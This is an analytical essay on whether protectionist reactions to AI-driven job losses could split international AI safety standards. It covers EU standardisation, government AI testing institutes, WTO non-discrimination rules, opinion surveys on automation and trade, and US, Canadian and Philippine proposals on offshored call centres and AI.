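# How protectionist reactions to AI job losses could divide international AI safety standards

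## What shared AI safety standards are and how job losses could divide them

AI safety standards are written specifications for building, testing and monitoring AI so that it does not cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems. The same AI model often goes on sale in dozens of countries at once, and officials who work on AI safety tend to want tests that all of those countries can use. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, argued in December 2025 that the approach to evaluating these systems has to be global because developers build and release them globally (UK government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

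Trade politics could work against shared standards. AI displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do. If it becomes widespread, governments may respond with protectionism, meaning measures that shield domestic firms or workers from foreign competition. The familiar form is the tariff, a tax on imports, but customs officers cannot easily tax a model that customers use over the internet. A government trying to hold back foreign AI would more likely use a non-tariff barrier, which is a rule or procedure, other than an import tax, that makes foreign products harder or more expensive to sell. Safety requirements would suit this purpose because hardly anyone objects to safety. The result could be fragmentation, in which differences between countries' rules or tests stop one country from accepting products, certificates or test results that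 another accepts.

### Rules, tests and recognition

Trade lawyers keep apart four things that everyday speech runs together.

A standard is a published technical specification that is voluntary unless a law requires it. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. Companies adopt it because customers ask for it or because it helps them stay organised, and no government fines them for ignoring it.

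A technical regulation is a product requirement that is compulsory by law. The European Union's AI Act contains many of them. For example, from December 2027 a firm that sells job applicant screening software in the EU will have to meet the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems.

Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a requirement. For example, a 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of automated tools used for employment decisions (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

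Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's tests, certificates or rules as good enough. If Japan and the EU made such an agreement for hiring software, a laboratory in Osaka could certify that a Japanese product meets EU requirements, and the product could be sold in the EU without being tested again there. This kind of recognition requires only that each side trust the other's laboratories, so Japan would not have to adopt the EU requirements for its own market.

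A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. It usually produces a finding, such as how often the model completed a simulated cyberattack, rather than a pass or a fail. A regulator can use the finding to decide whether a model meets a legal requirement, but governments also run safety evaluations where no law sets a requirement.

### Who writes the rules and runs the tests

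The main bodies that write international standards are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, and a joint ISO/IEC committee handles AI. Their standards are voluntary unless a legislature, a regulator or a large buyer requires them.

Europe has its own pair of standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), and their voluntary standards can gain legal effect unusually directly. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that fill in the detail, and publishes references to the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one of these "harmonised standards" gains a presumption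 of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that its product complies with the part of the law the standard covers. A company may show compliance by other means, but then it has to do the work of proving it.

The EU's standards process has run late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers, in a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI inside already regulated products. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared only in October 2026. Its number is EN 18286:2026, according to *La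 Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), a report on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The following month Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the remaining standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request also matters for trade, because a foreign firm that cannot see how a committee wrote a specification cannot easily tell a safety requirement from a favour to a local competitor.

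The arrangement is different for the most capable models. The EU AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any harmonised standards for these models. It instead points providers to a Code of Practice, which cannot give a presumption of conformity, according to European Parliament Research. Supervision so far consists largely of asking questions. In November 2026 the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, such as how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes those requests and an open letter from three civil-society groups, who complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about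 themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check evaluation results, for example.

Governments test advanced AI models mostly through public AI institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes have had an international network since November 2024. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, home to the strongest freely downloadable models, is not a member.

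The network works on evaluation methods. In Seoul in 2026, it completed its first best-practice document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable and elicit a model's best performance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises evaluators but does not require members to accept one another's results. The institutes also answer to their own governments. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for sound measurement. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls, so the officials who decide on trade restrictions and those who test models work under the same department head.

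Many other AI standards and laws exist alongside the work of these bodies. Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations, and report that firms do not know which frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Robert Dickens, a lawyer at White & Case in London, said in the International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* in May 2026 that the new national laws have "very substantial inconsistencies", though he also saw some core principles emerging. Such inconsistencies can arise without protectionism, because legislatures with different legal traditions are working fast on a new technology. Protectionism would therefore affect a system that is already uneven, and the effect to look for is additional or more damaging division.

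### The World Trade Organization

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) use it to agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. Its central rule is against discrimination. Van den Bossche's *Principles of Non-Discrimination* explains in simple terms that the most-favoured-nation obligation forbids a country from discriminating between other countries, and the national treatment obligation forbids it from favouring itself over them. A government that required safety tests for Brazilian hiring software but not for the same kind of software from Canada would violate most-favoured-nation treatment. If it tested all foreign software but exempted its own, it would violate national treatment. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, applies both obligations to product rules and conformity assessment, and adds legal tests for rules that treat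 everyone alike on paper but obstruct trade unnecessarily. A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers services. Lawyers have not settled which of the two governs a model that customers use over the internet, and the obligations differ.

### Three levels at which countries can drift apart

"Fragmented standards" can describe quite different situations, some of them much worse for safety than others.

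Countries can use the same safety evaluations even if their rules differ. One country might ban any model able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, while its neighbour requires only that the developer publish an assessment of the danger. A developer would have to satisfy both laws and might release the model in only one country. Both regulators could still read the same safety evaluation and apply their own law to its findings.

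Countries may refuse each other's certificates even if their rules are identical. If each government accepts certificates only from laboratories on its own soil, a developer must pay for the same test twice and wait longer. The TBT Agreement treats this problem separately from differences in the rules themselves. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting other countries' regulations as equivalent to their own. They must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. This condition gives governments wide discretion to reject foreign results.

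Or countries may lose the shared test evidence that both rules and certificates depend on. Data localization laws, which require data to be stored or processed inside a country or ban sending it abroad, might keep a foreign regulator from seeing the logs of a test. Laboratories may also test in ways that make their results impossible to compare. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of completing a certain hacking task each time it tries. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will usually record a failure. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record a success about 89 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. Both laboratories tested the same model honestly, but their governments will get opposite impressions of it. To address this kind of mismatch, the network's guidance asks evaluators to pay attention to the settings under which a model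 runs and the criteria used to score it.

Countries can share evidence while keeping different rules, as in the biological-weapons example, or adopt identical rules while each gathers its own evidence. Shared evidence matters most for safety, whereas duplicate certificates mainly cost money. When a government tester finds that a new model can break into hospital networks, regulators elsewhere can act on the finding only if they receive it and trust how the tester obtained it, whatever their own laws require of developers.

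The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns of growing regulatory fragmentation and also simulates the effect of AI on trade. With universal AI adoption and high productivity growth, real trade growth up to 2040 is almost 14 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, compared with just under 7 points with uneven adoption and low productivity growth. The gap between these figures reflects differences in adoption and productivity growth, so it is not an estimate of what divergent safety rules would cost or what regulators would lose if they stopped sharing tests.

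### From job loss to separate safety tests

People who lose work to AI might want barriers against foreign companies partly because, in most of the world, the AI is foreign. The WTO Secretariat expects the development and control of AI to stay concentrated in large economies and a few companies. When a French publisher replaces its translators with an American model, the translators lose their work to an import. The Secretariat also observes that automation can reduce the need to outsource services, so workers in countries that depend on outsourcing contracts could lose them to AI supplied by the countries that used to hire them. The connection is weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are, because a barrier against foreign AI would do little for an American whose job went to an American model.

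The claim that job losses could divide AI safety standards is a chain with five links.

1. People lose work to AI, or come to fear that they will. Fear may be enough, since voters can react to a forecast. The link fails if displacement stays small, or comes so slowly that people find other work and hardly notice it as a shock.
2. Voters want trade barriers in response. They might want something else: retraining, higher taxes on AI companies, unemployment pay, or limits on all AI wherever it comes from.
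3. Governments pass measures that reach AI. Politicians can disappoint voters, and a government can also answer anger about AI with tariffs on steel or cars, which leave AI models alone.
4. The measures take the form of product, data or testing rules. A subsidy for domestic developers, or a preference for them in government purchasing, is protectionist too, but it changes no safety requirement.
5. Those rules stop countries from relying on each other's safety evaluations. This is where the levels matter. A protectionist product rule may leave the evidence untouched, and AI institutes may go on exchanging results while their trade ministries quarrel.

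A chain like this seems more likely to hold than it is, because each step sounds plausible once the previous one is granted. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The 70 per cent figure is only illustrative. Some links are probably much stronger and others much weaker, and a severe wave of job losses could strengthen several at once.

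The arithmetic also leaves out other routes to divided standards. Security rivalry or different legal traditions can split safety testing even if nobody loses a job. Divergence between countries is therefore poor evidence for the chain by itself. Better evidence would be a law whose sponsors defended it as protection for displaced workers and which then kept out a foreign certificate or test result. Uuk reports, however, that after the American midterm elections of November 2026 the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, partly in the hope that voters' anger at technology companies would make one easier to reach. On that view, the same anger that leads to barriers in the chain could help produce common rules. The links in the chain have to be judged separately, because each can fail on its own and the evidence for each is of a different kind, from opinion experiments to treaty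 texts to the practice of testing laboratories.

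## Whether job losses to AI make voters want trade barriers

By late 2026 AI had probably reduced the number of office jobs in the United States, mostly because companies stopped hiring rather than because they laid people off. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (2026), by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a retraining non-profit, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have produced. The estimate compares the roughly 31.9 million people who hold such jobs with the roughly 33.4 million expected on the 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

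The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly moved in the economy as a whole. That contrast points towards AI, but some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired heavily during the pandemic. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that office employment would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

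Other figures show no wave of layoffs. Unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, but the country needs fewer new jobs to keep people employed because its workforce is ageing and immigration is lower. The monthly layoff rate in October was 1 per cent, near its historic low (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, which are among the fields that look most exposed to AI.

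Forecasts for 2027 put unemployment between 4.1 and 4.5 per cent. Over a longer period, the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs, but also that the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces.

Slow hiring may affect politics differently from mass layoffs. When a factory closes, many workers lose their jobs at once. A graduate whose applications go unanswered has no former employer to be angry with and cannot easily tell whether AI, interest rates or bad luck is responsible. That could keep anger low, or it could leave people open to whatever explanation a politician offers.

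Many people already fear losing work to AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa et al., 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among respondents who read no political message, 66 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24 per cent expected an increase.

It is less certain whether people vote on that fear. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a May post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a commentator's reading of a survey by the pollster David Shor, in which AI ranked 29th among Americans' most important issues. The commentator adds that Americans have disliked social media for a decade without much political result. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, predicts that AI policy will be the most important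 issue of the 2028 presidential election, while conceding that most Americans would find this absurd.

### What people ask for

The most direct evidence on trade barriers comes from a survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians that five political scientists ran in November 2023. They describe it in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay with the same title as McGuire's piece. The researchers wrote 81 scenarios in which either AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed prices and employment by different amounts. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25 per cent more data science positions. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to see either four scenarios about AI or four about offshoring. Respondents then rated five policies from 1 (strong opposition) to 5 (strong support).

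| Policy | Average, all respondents | Average, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | about 4 | roughly 3.5 |
| Regulation of AI or offshoring | second place, no figure given | no figure given |
| More social spending | third place, no figure given | well below 3.5 |
| Immigration limits | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Trade limits | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Trade limits came last overall, with an average score of 3.2, close to the neutral midpoint of 3. Among Republicans, trade limits drew about as much support as retraining, and immigration limits drew the most. The paper states in one place that respondents of every party put retraining first, but its Republican figures contradict this.

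The survey's design limits what the 3.2 can prove. Respondents could support every policy at once, so they never had to choose between a tariff and a training course or consider what either would cost. The essay gives no separate averages for people who read about AI and people who read about offshoring, which is the more obvious reason to want trade limits. Many Americans also favoured tariffs in 2023 for reasons unconnected with AI, and the essay reports no group that read about neither AI nor offshoring, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 3.2 is a response to job losses.

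In the journal article *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, the same team (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues) analyzes the survey's scenarios as a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to measure how much each one influences people. In every scenario, respondents cared about price changes at least as much as job changes. They also preferred AI to offshoring, and this preference was strongest among Democrats. If voters care that much about prices, a trade barrier could lose support once they notice that it makes foreign AI more expensive, and cheap AI services might reduce some of the anger about jobs.

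The people most afraid of AI want different policies from everyone else. In *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues analysed the beliefs of 6,056 Americans and Canadians using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers. They found four groups (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). A large part of the public sees AI as a threat that will harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These people prefer policies that delay job loss, such as heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems, over policies that help workers adapt.

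Support for delaying job loss is support for limits on AI, which need not be protectionist. A ban on automated claims handling, for instance, would stop a French insurer from buying the software from either a French or an American company. Some voters want both limits on AI and protectionist policies, though. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro, who teaches there, separates "complementers", who expect AI to enhance workers' skills, from "substituters", who expect it to replace them. Substituters lean towards immigration limits and robot taxes, which charge companies that replace people with machines. Magistro says attitudes are still very malleable.

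In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies did the regulating, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. They also favored international rules over national ones, but by a margin only about a quarter as large.

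Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference, so support for shared rules was weakest in the two countries that dominate AI development. The preference for international rules was also weaker for proposals about AI at work than for proposals about AI in war. This makes the result less reassuring here, because job losses are what would start the protectionist reaction. Still, if voters already wanted their governments to regulate AI alone, the experiment should have found a preference for national rules in more than one of the seven countries.

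### Why a worker displaced by a machine may blame foreigners

Trade limits would do little for someone who lost their job to software. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, explains support for them as a mistake about what caused the job losses. Several ordinary habits of thought make that mistake easy.

A worker whose job feels less secure because machines can do more of it cannot easily see the cause. A plant that moves to Mexico makes the evening news, but one that buys better machines and stops replacing retirees does not. American news also dwells on the harm that trade does. Wu cites a study of more than 40 years of trade coverage, which found that bad news produced almost 40 per cent more stories than good news.

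Most people also like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9 per cent of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing technology would be bad. And people tend to think its risks won't affect them. In 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths expected their own job to still exist.

Politicians then blame foreign workers and immigrants, who fit a story about "us" and "them" better than a machine does. Walls and tariffs are also easier to explain to voters than a plan to slow down innovation. Wu adds that blaming an outside group can restore a person's sense of control, and that people who already believe foreigners gain at their expense accept the story easily. Anxious workers therefore end up sincerely supporting trade barriers.

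To test this, Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large, nationally representative survey. Wu matched 2,652 respondents to detailed occupations based on their own descriptions of their jobs. Wu then used estimates by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne to give each occupation a risk of future automation from 0 (computers cannot do the job) to 1 (computers could do all of it). Workers at higher risk were more opposed to free trade agreements and more in favour of reducing immigration. Both results held after controlling for education, income, party, nationalism, attitudes to other ethnic groups, imports in the worker's industry and how easily the job could move abroad.

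The effects are moderate. With controls, the coefficient for opposing trade is 0.32, so the odds of giving a more anti-trade answer were about 1.4 times (e^0.32) as high for a worker at the top of the risk scale as for a similar worker at the bottom. For two workers half the scale apart, the ratio would be only about 1.2. For immigration, the coefficient is 0.46 and the odds ratio about 1.6. Wu found no significant effect on attitudes to offshoring, perhaps because 70 per cent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it, which left little room for a difference.

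Wu found that workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to trade agreements even in occupations that imports barely touch, such as teaching, firefighting and restaurant serving. Wu analyzed these occupations separately because the same jobs might be exposed to both machines and imports, in which case the workers might be right about trade. The coefficient (0.35) was about the same as for the whole workforce, which is hard to explain as workers correctly judging their own interests.

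Wu also looked at 987 people who were unemployed or had left the labour force. Those whose old occupations were more automated were more hostile to trade. Among people still in work, however, those in heavily automated jobs were friendlier to trade. Wu's explanation is that they had kept their jobs and gained from automation, because better machines made their firms more competitive. If that is right, AI could make office workers who keep their jobs more supportive of free trade.

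The study compares different people at one moment, so something else about risky jobs could produce both the insecurity and the hostility to trade. Wu also infers blame from policy views instead of observing it. The essay in *Foreign Affairs* cites stronger causal evidence from a separate experiment by Wu on how Americans react when they learn that robots threaten employment. Republicans became markedly more hostile to immigrants, and Democrats turned against trade. Hardly anyone favoured slowing the technology.

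That last finding fits poorly with the popularity of AI regulation in 2023 and with the bans that some respondents in the *Public Opinion Quarterly* study supported. Opinion may have changed as the technology did. When the 2016 survey asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. AI now has well-known companies and chief executives whom people can dislike, and data centres that people live near. A *Newsday* column reports that local opponents blocked or stalled 48 data-centre projects, worth a combined $156 billion, in 2025. People blame the wrong cause only when they cannot see the real one or do not want to blame it, and both conditions are becoming less true of AI.

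Outside the United States and China, however, people who blamed foreigners for AI would be mostly right, since the AI that replaces them is usually foreign. They would naturally demand limits on foreign AI, a kind of trade barrier that could extend to safety standards. Neither Magistro and colleagues nor Battiston and colleagues included such limits among the policies that respondents could choose, so any estimate of their popularity is a guess.

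### How far AI resembles globalization

The usual precedent is the reaction against trade in the 2010s, particularly against the "China shock", the American job losses that followed a surge of Chinese imports. Economists disagree about how much trade contributed to the decline in American factory jobs. Wu cites one estimate that productivity gains from new technology caused more than 85 per cent of manufacturing job losses between 2000 and 2010 and trade only 13 per cent, and another that export growth roughly offset the jobs lost to Chinese imports. Voters and candidates blamed trade anyway. The broad American tariffs on Chinese goods came in 2018, years after most of the losses, so the lack of a strong reaction to AI in 2026 does not rule out a later one.

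Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who now leads the Council on Foreign Relations, compared AI with globalization in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* in September 2026. He sees the same fear of losing work in both, and the same complaint that the gains go to a few. Globalization lowered prices for nearly everyone, but shoppers did not credit it for that. People also lose control over decisions in both cases, because distant managers decided where supply chains ran and AI systems now reach conclusions that even their makers cannot fully explain. Promoters of both told the public that the change was inevitable.

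His account also gives reasons to doubt the parallel. Globalization made goods cheaper while it was taking jobs, but he expects AI's wider benefits to arrive years or even decades after the fortunes it makes in San Francisco. That should make AI harder to defend politically than trade was. Yet people preferred AI to offshoring when Magistro and colleagues gave them scenarios with comparable effects on jobs and prices. Perhaps people object less to losing work to a machine than to a foreign worker, at least in hypothetical scenarios.

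Job losses to trade and to AI also differ in who gets the work. Trade moved jobs to foreign workers, and a government could promise to bring them back by closing the border. When software takes over the job of an accounts clerk in Ohio, no foreign clerk has it, so a tariff can't bring it back. Froman himself says the shipping container and broadband contributed more to globalization than any trade policy. If he is right, trade barriers were a blunt response even to the job losses that people correctly blamed on trade.

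AI may also put different people out of work than trade did. In the *Financial Times* article *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School argues that workers who lost their jobs to the China shock or Nafta, the North American trade agreement, then went unnoticed because they lacked professional networks and media skills. The dean expects the anger of suburban knowledge workers to drive the backlash against AI. People who used AI at work before it replaced them should be harder to persuade that immigrants took their jobs.

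Ramírez and colleagues expect most of the job losses to fall on a less suburban group. In their forecast, more than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport. If they are right, AI will hit many of the same kinds of worker that Wu studied.

### Why governments might choose barriers anyway

Fear of AI does not easily turn into political action. The survey by Battiston and colleagues included an experiment whose plan they had publicly registered in advance. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced statement by an invented politician about AI and automation, or to read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised this by 6.7 percentage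 points.

The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing, by 3 and 3.5 points. About 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, and about 3 per cent then did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views. The list of policies included no limits on trade or immigration, so the experiment did not test whether the pessimistic statement increases support for them.

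Battiston and colleagues think their results explain why parties have said so little about AI, since a speech on the subject shifts opinion only slightly and does not mobilise voters. They also cite earlier research in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring. These findings give politicians seeking anxious workers' votes a reason to talk about foreigners instead of software, even if those workers know that software threatens their jobs. Candidates could then start the misattribution, and voters would only have to go along with it.

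The *Foreign Affairs* essay accepts that voters prefer retraining and regulation to trade limits, but still expects many governments to choose barriers. Retraining schemes and bigger safety nets need legislation and a lot of money, and take years to show results. Deporting migrants rarely needs a new law, tariffs bring in revenue that a minister can announce, and both measures give voters someone to blame.

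The paper also describes a timing problem. Before a technology spreads, those who will profit from it have a reason to promise compensation to those who will lose, because they need political consent. Once it has spread, reversing it is too costly, so they have little reason to keep the promise. The paper notes that most rich countries built no large retraining systems after trade cut their factory jobs.

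Compensation seems to work where governments pay for it. The essay cites the political economist Yotam Margalit's finding that during George W. Bush's presidency, the governing party did better in counties where more laid-off workers qualified for retraining. The demand for barriers may therefore depend heavily on what governments do in the first years of displacement. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training, or about $45 per worker if all 11 million in the McKinsey estimate needed help.

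Elected officials may also misjudge what their voters want. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* reports that, in parallel surveys, 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of their constituents held systematically different beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers and workers. Politicians who misread the public could pass trade barriers that few voters want, or fail to pass ones that many would support.

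The argument that barriers are quick and cheap is convincing for tariffs and deportations, but neither changes how anyone tests an AI model. The essay lists regulating AI among the slow measures, with retraining, because it needs legislation. The delays to Europe's AI Act standards support this view. A government in a hurry to respond to anger about jobs would probably start with measures that don't affect AI safety standards. A rule aimed at foreign AI would take longer, but it could draw on both the popularity of regulation and the weaker support for trade limits, and its sponsors would not have to tell voters whether its purpose was to regulate AI or to limit trade.

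## Labour laws aimed at foreign AI and offshore work, and what trade law allows

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would penalise companies that send customer-service work abroad and let callers who reach a chatbot ask for a person in the United States. Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced it as S. 2495 on 29 July 2025. Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a House version, H.R. 4954, two weeks later.

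### The American call-centre bill

The US Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* would require employers with 50 or more call-centre workers to notify the Secretary of Labor at least 120 days before moving 30 per cent or more of a centre's call volume abroad, whether to their own site or to a contractor's. Employers that failed to give notice would face a fine of up to $10,000 a day.

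The Labor Department would then put the employer on a public list for up to five years. A listed employer could get no new federal grants or federally guaranteed loans for five years. One that already had a grant would pay back 8.3 per cent of it for each month on the list, or 99.6 per cent over a year, after which the agency would cancel the award. An employer could get off the list by bringing the work home and hiring at least as many Americans as it had employed at the original centre. The Secretary could waive the ban on grants and loans if it would threaten national security, cause substantial job losses in the United States or harm the environment. Federal agencies would also have to prefer unlisted employers when awarding contracts, and require that any call-centre work under a federal contract be done in the United States.

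The disclosure rules apply much more widely, to almost any business that talks to American customers. An agent abroad would have to state their location at the start of a call and offer a transfer to someone in the United States. A business that uses AI would have to disclose it and offer an immediate transfer to a human operator "who is physically located in the United States". The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, would enforce these rules, and businesses would certify each year whether they had complied.

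The bill is much harder on offshoring than on AI. An employer that replaces 500 agents in Ohio with an American chatbot has moved no work abroad, so it would stay off the list and keep its grants. A listed employer could get off the list by amending its foreign contract so that all the employees who do the work are in the United States. A contract under which software does all the work would arguably meet that condition. The penalties could therefore speed up the automation of the jobs they are supposed to protect. The bill's only provision on AI's effect on employment orders a report on job losses in call centres that serve the federal government.

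The AI rules also treat foreign and domestic systems alike. A company using a chatbot from Paris would have to make the same disclosure and offer the same transfer to a human as one using a chatbot from San Francisco. The protectionist part is the requirement that the human be in the United States. Foreign and American AI suppliers would both lose some business to American call-centre workers, but neither would have to pass a new safety test.

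Neither version has got far. The Senate bill went to the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee the day it was introduced, and the tracker Congress Docket showed no further action in June 2026. The House bill went to four committees, according to the tracker PolicySoup. At the start of September, another tracker, PRIA, still listed it as "Introduced", with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. If the present Congress passes neither bill before it ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

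A federal regulator may act sooner. In March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and cable companies, voted to seek comment on rules for their customer service. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), the FCC proposes a cap on the share of calls that a company may handle abroad and asks whether 30 per cent would be the right figure. Companies would have to tell callers when an agent is abroad and transfer them to an American centre on request. They could handle passwords, Social Security numbers and bank details only inside the United States, and could not use call centres in "foreign adversary" nations. The proposed rules are about people in foreign call centres more than about AI. The FCC published them in the Federal Register on 23 April as a proposed rule, and no final rule appears to have followed.

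The FCC's chairman wrote in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), "It is time for this offshoring to end". The proposal mentions lost American jobs in its opening paragraph, then argues mainly from poor service, privacy and national security. These concerns are real. In one case, call-centre staff in three foreign countries took the customer information needed to unlock stolen phones and sold it. But a cap is a poor way to protect privacy. If foreign agents endanger customers' data, they would still do so on the 30 per cent of calls that the cap allows them to handle, and the separate rule on passwords and bank details already covers the worst danger. The FCC answers that a cap balances its aims against the companies' costs. A cap is also a sensible way to move jobs to the United States, and the FCC asks for evidence of that benefit too.

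### Proposals in Canada, the Philippines and New York

Testimony in Canada has combined the same reasons, this time applying them to foreign AI. On 30 April 2026 a witness told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada (2026) that foreign-owned AI tools, and the data centres abroad that support them, put Canadians' personal information at risk. The witness wanted that information kept in Canada and urged the country to consider bringing its offshored call centres home. The request combined job protection, data localization and suspicion of foreign AI, but the government had proposed no bill to carry it out. In Narcity's *Telecom union wants restrictions over use of AI*, Leblanc, a union representative, estimates that the industry lost roughly 20,000 jobs to automation and offshoring over 10 to 15 years, without separating the two causes. Leblanc wanted companies to tell customers when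 they are dealing with AI and governments to restrict the use of AI to monitor workers.

The Philippines has the opposite interest, because American companies sent much of their call-centre work there. *US call center bill a threat to Pinoy BPO employees*, by the Manila labour group CTUHR, treats the American bill as part of Donald Trump's protectionism, although the bill's lead sponsors in both chambers are Democrats. It also notes that AI threatens the same workers. Philippine lawmakers have concentrated on AI and on working conditions. In 2023 Representative Arjo Atayde proposed to prohibit employers from replacing workers with AI (Mangaluz, *House bill seeks to prevent workers from losing jobs to AI*, 2023). By June 2026 the current Congress had about 40 House bills and 7 Senate bills on AI, ranging from regulatory frameworks to worker protection, according to Rappler's *How AI governance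 is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). In January 2026 senators held a hearing on a bill for the welfare of outsourcing workers, which UNTV News' *Senate move to bolster safeguards for BPO workforce* (2026) describes as a response to gaps in their protection.

Atayde's proposal targeted Philippine employers and would have applied equally to Philippine and foreign software. But the Philippines imports most of its advanced AI, so foreign suppliers would have borne most of the lost sales. A rule like this can restrict trade heavily even if no one intended it to.

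New York State has begun using its law on advance notice of mass layoffs to make employers more open about layoffs connected with AI. The measure puts no burden on foreign suppliers.

### A "human-first" rule under WTO law

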